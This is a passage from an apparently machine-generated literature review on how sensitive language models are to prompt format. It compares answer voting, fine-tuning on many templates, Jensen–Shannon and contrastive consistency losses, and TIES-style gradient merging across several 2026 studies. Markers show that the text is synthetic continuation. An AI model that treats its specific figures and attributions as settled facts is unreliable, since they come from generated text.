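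Voting reduced the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task, and by at least 44% in nine of them. Some of this reduction is automatic, because votes that combine several formats vary less than single formats do. A vote among five formats also requires the model to generate five answers instead of one.

The lower spread of the larger models agrees with earlier work. He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) compared plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), they found that no format was always best and that the more capable models were less sensitive to format, but still sensitive. Scale may not be the only reason, because developers can also train models on varied prompts. NVIDIA, for instance, publishes a recipe for generating thousands of introductions and format instructions to reduce prompt sensitivity.

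Most newer measurements of format sensitivity cover models that are smaller or older than the best models of 2026. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports 140,000 replies from four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks, with five kinds of text around the question. It pads the prompts to the same number of characters, so that prompt length can't explain the differences, and finds that sensitivity varies sharply between models.

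In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), six models answered mathematics questions under six prompt wordings. Qwen3-32B scored 51.4% with one wording and 34.8% with another. The original test allowed only 50 tokens and required the answer in a box, so some of the variation probably comes from unfinished or unboxed answers.

No published study appears to have measured the performance spread of the strongest models of late 2026 across a large set of formats. The closest evidence is the padding test of Claude Opus 4.5 in Brittlebench and the small test of wordings in *AlienBench*.

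### Why other studies found gains on new templates

Hejabi and colleagues reported that Flip-Flop Consistency improved answers on templates held out of training. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, found that training on several templates usually improved results even on new tasks. Fine-tuning on varied formats looks much less useful in the 52-task comparison, but the three studies measured different things:

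| | Seleznyov and colleagues | Hejabi and colleagues | Sadrieh and Štefánik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Untrained model with two solved examples | Original model | Fine-tuning on one template per dataset |
| Training data | Up to 1,000 labelled questions from each test task | Unlabelled questions from one dataset | 48 labelled datasets, with different tasks from the test |
| Variants in training | Several layouts per question | 5 or 10 written templates in the held-out test | All suitable written templates for each dataset |
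| Main measures | Accuracy and spread | Agreement and F1 | Average, best and worst template scores |

Much of the difference comes from the baseline. Sadrieh and Štefánik scored replies from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct answer. On Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning on a single template gave a score of 0.210 on the worst template, while training on several templates, with one template per batch, gave 0.363. Few-shot prompting did worse than training, with an average score of only 0.192.

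Qwen3-8B started out much stronger. With four solved examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, it scored 0.469 on the worst template, close to the 0.477 to 0.485 of the best multi-template methods. Training on varied templates can therefore lose most of its advantage when compared with giving a capable model good examples. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned models that already followed instructions, so their results should be closer to those for Qwen3-8B.

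Few-shot prompting can itself be improved. Ngweta and colleagues gave each of five solved examples a different format and asked the model to rewrite each one in another format. On one task, Llama 3 70B's accuracy had ranged from 24.8% to 52.4% depending on the format, and with this method it was between 46.4% and 53.5%. On another, accuracy rose by more than 55 points in both the best and worst formats, but the spread between them only fell from 9.0 to 8.3 points. On some tasks, the method increased the spread.

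Whether a method appears to help also depends on the measure. Templates can come to agree on more questions while the spread stays the same, which Hejabi and colleagues would count as an improvement and Seleznyov and colleagues would count as no change.

The kinds of prompt variation also differ, and a model that is robust to new layouts may not be robust to reworded instructions. The results on outside data are less contradictory than they seem, because Sadrieh and Štefánik trained on 48 selected datasets with human-written templates, whereas the cross-domain test used short-answer examples from a general collection.

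Even in the more favourable results, models remain considerably sensitive to prompt wording. In Sadrieh and Štefánik's experiments, the gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40–57% of performance. On Llama 3.1 8B, several multi-template methods significantly lowered the score on the worst template.

### Consistency losses and conflicting updates

Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested the Jensen–Shannon loss of Qiang and colleagues and the contrastive loss of Yan and colleagues. Neither reliably beat training on varied templates alone, although the contrastive loss gave the best average score on Qwen3-8B, and the Jensen–Shannon loss gave the best accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B under a different scoring method. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the weight of the Jensen–Shannon loss on only two small models and did not tune the contrastive loss, so better settings might help.

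Their measurements suggest why the gains were small. On new examples from the training tasks, the Jensen–Shannon loss made the two Llama models' predictions more alike across templates than any other method did, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. Training on varied templates alone had already reduced the divergence between predictions by a factor of about two to five on the training tasks, leaving little for the extra loss to reduce. Qiang and colleagues may have obtained better results because they trained and tested on the same task and the same three kinds of alteration.

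How templates are batched during training also matters. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that putting all the templates for a question in one batch worked less well than using one template per batch. They calculated a separate gradient for each template and found that, for 57–64% of the model's parameters, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs, so they partly cancel when averaged.

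Sadrieh therefore adapted TIES, a method for merging models, to combine the gradients from different templates. It drops the smallest values, finds the majority sign for each parameter and averages only the values with that sign. If three templates give gradients of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.6, the ordinary average is 0.1, but TIES gives 0.45. A related method drops values at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. When Sadrieh trained all of a model's weights, the two methods nearly halved the variation between templates on individual questions, with little loss of accuracy. Seleznyov and colleagues used LoRA instead, for which this benefit has not been established.

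### Methods outside the comparison

The 52-task comparison includes one explicit invariance penalty, the Jensen–Shannon loss, which encourages pairwise invariance of the output. It does not test domain-adversarial training, invariant risk minimization, contrastive losses or voting for pseudo-labels, so the parallel with DomainBed is only partial. In both, adding a penalty did not beat simpler training on varied data, but DomainBed tested several kinds of penalty, including the two main methods from vision.

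Those two methods would also have had little to correct in the main comparison. Seleznyov and colleagues chose its formats at random, so the format did not systematically predict the answer.
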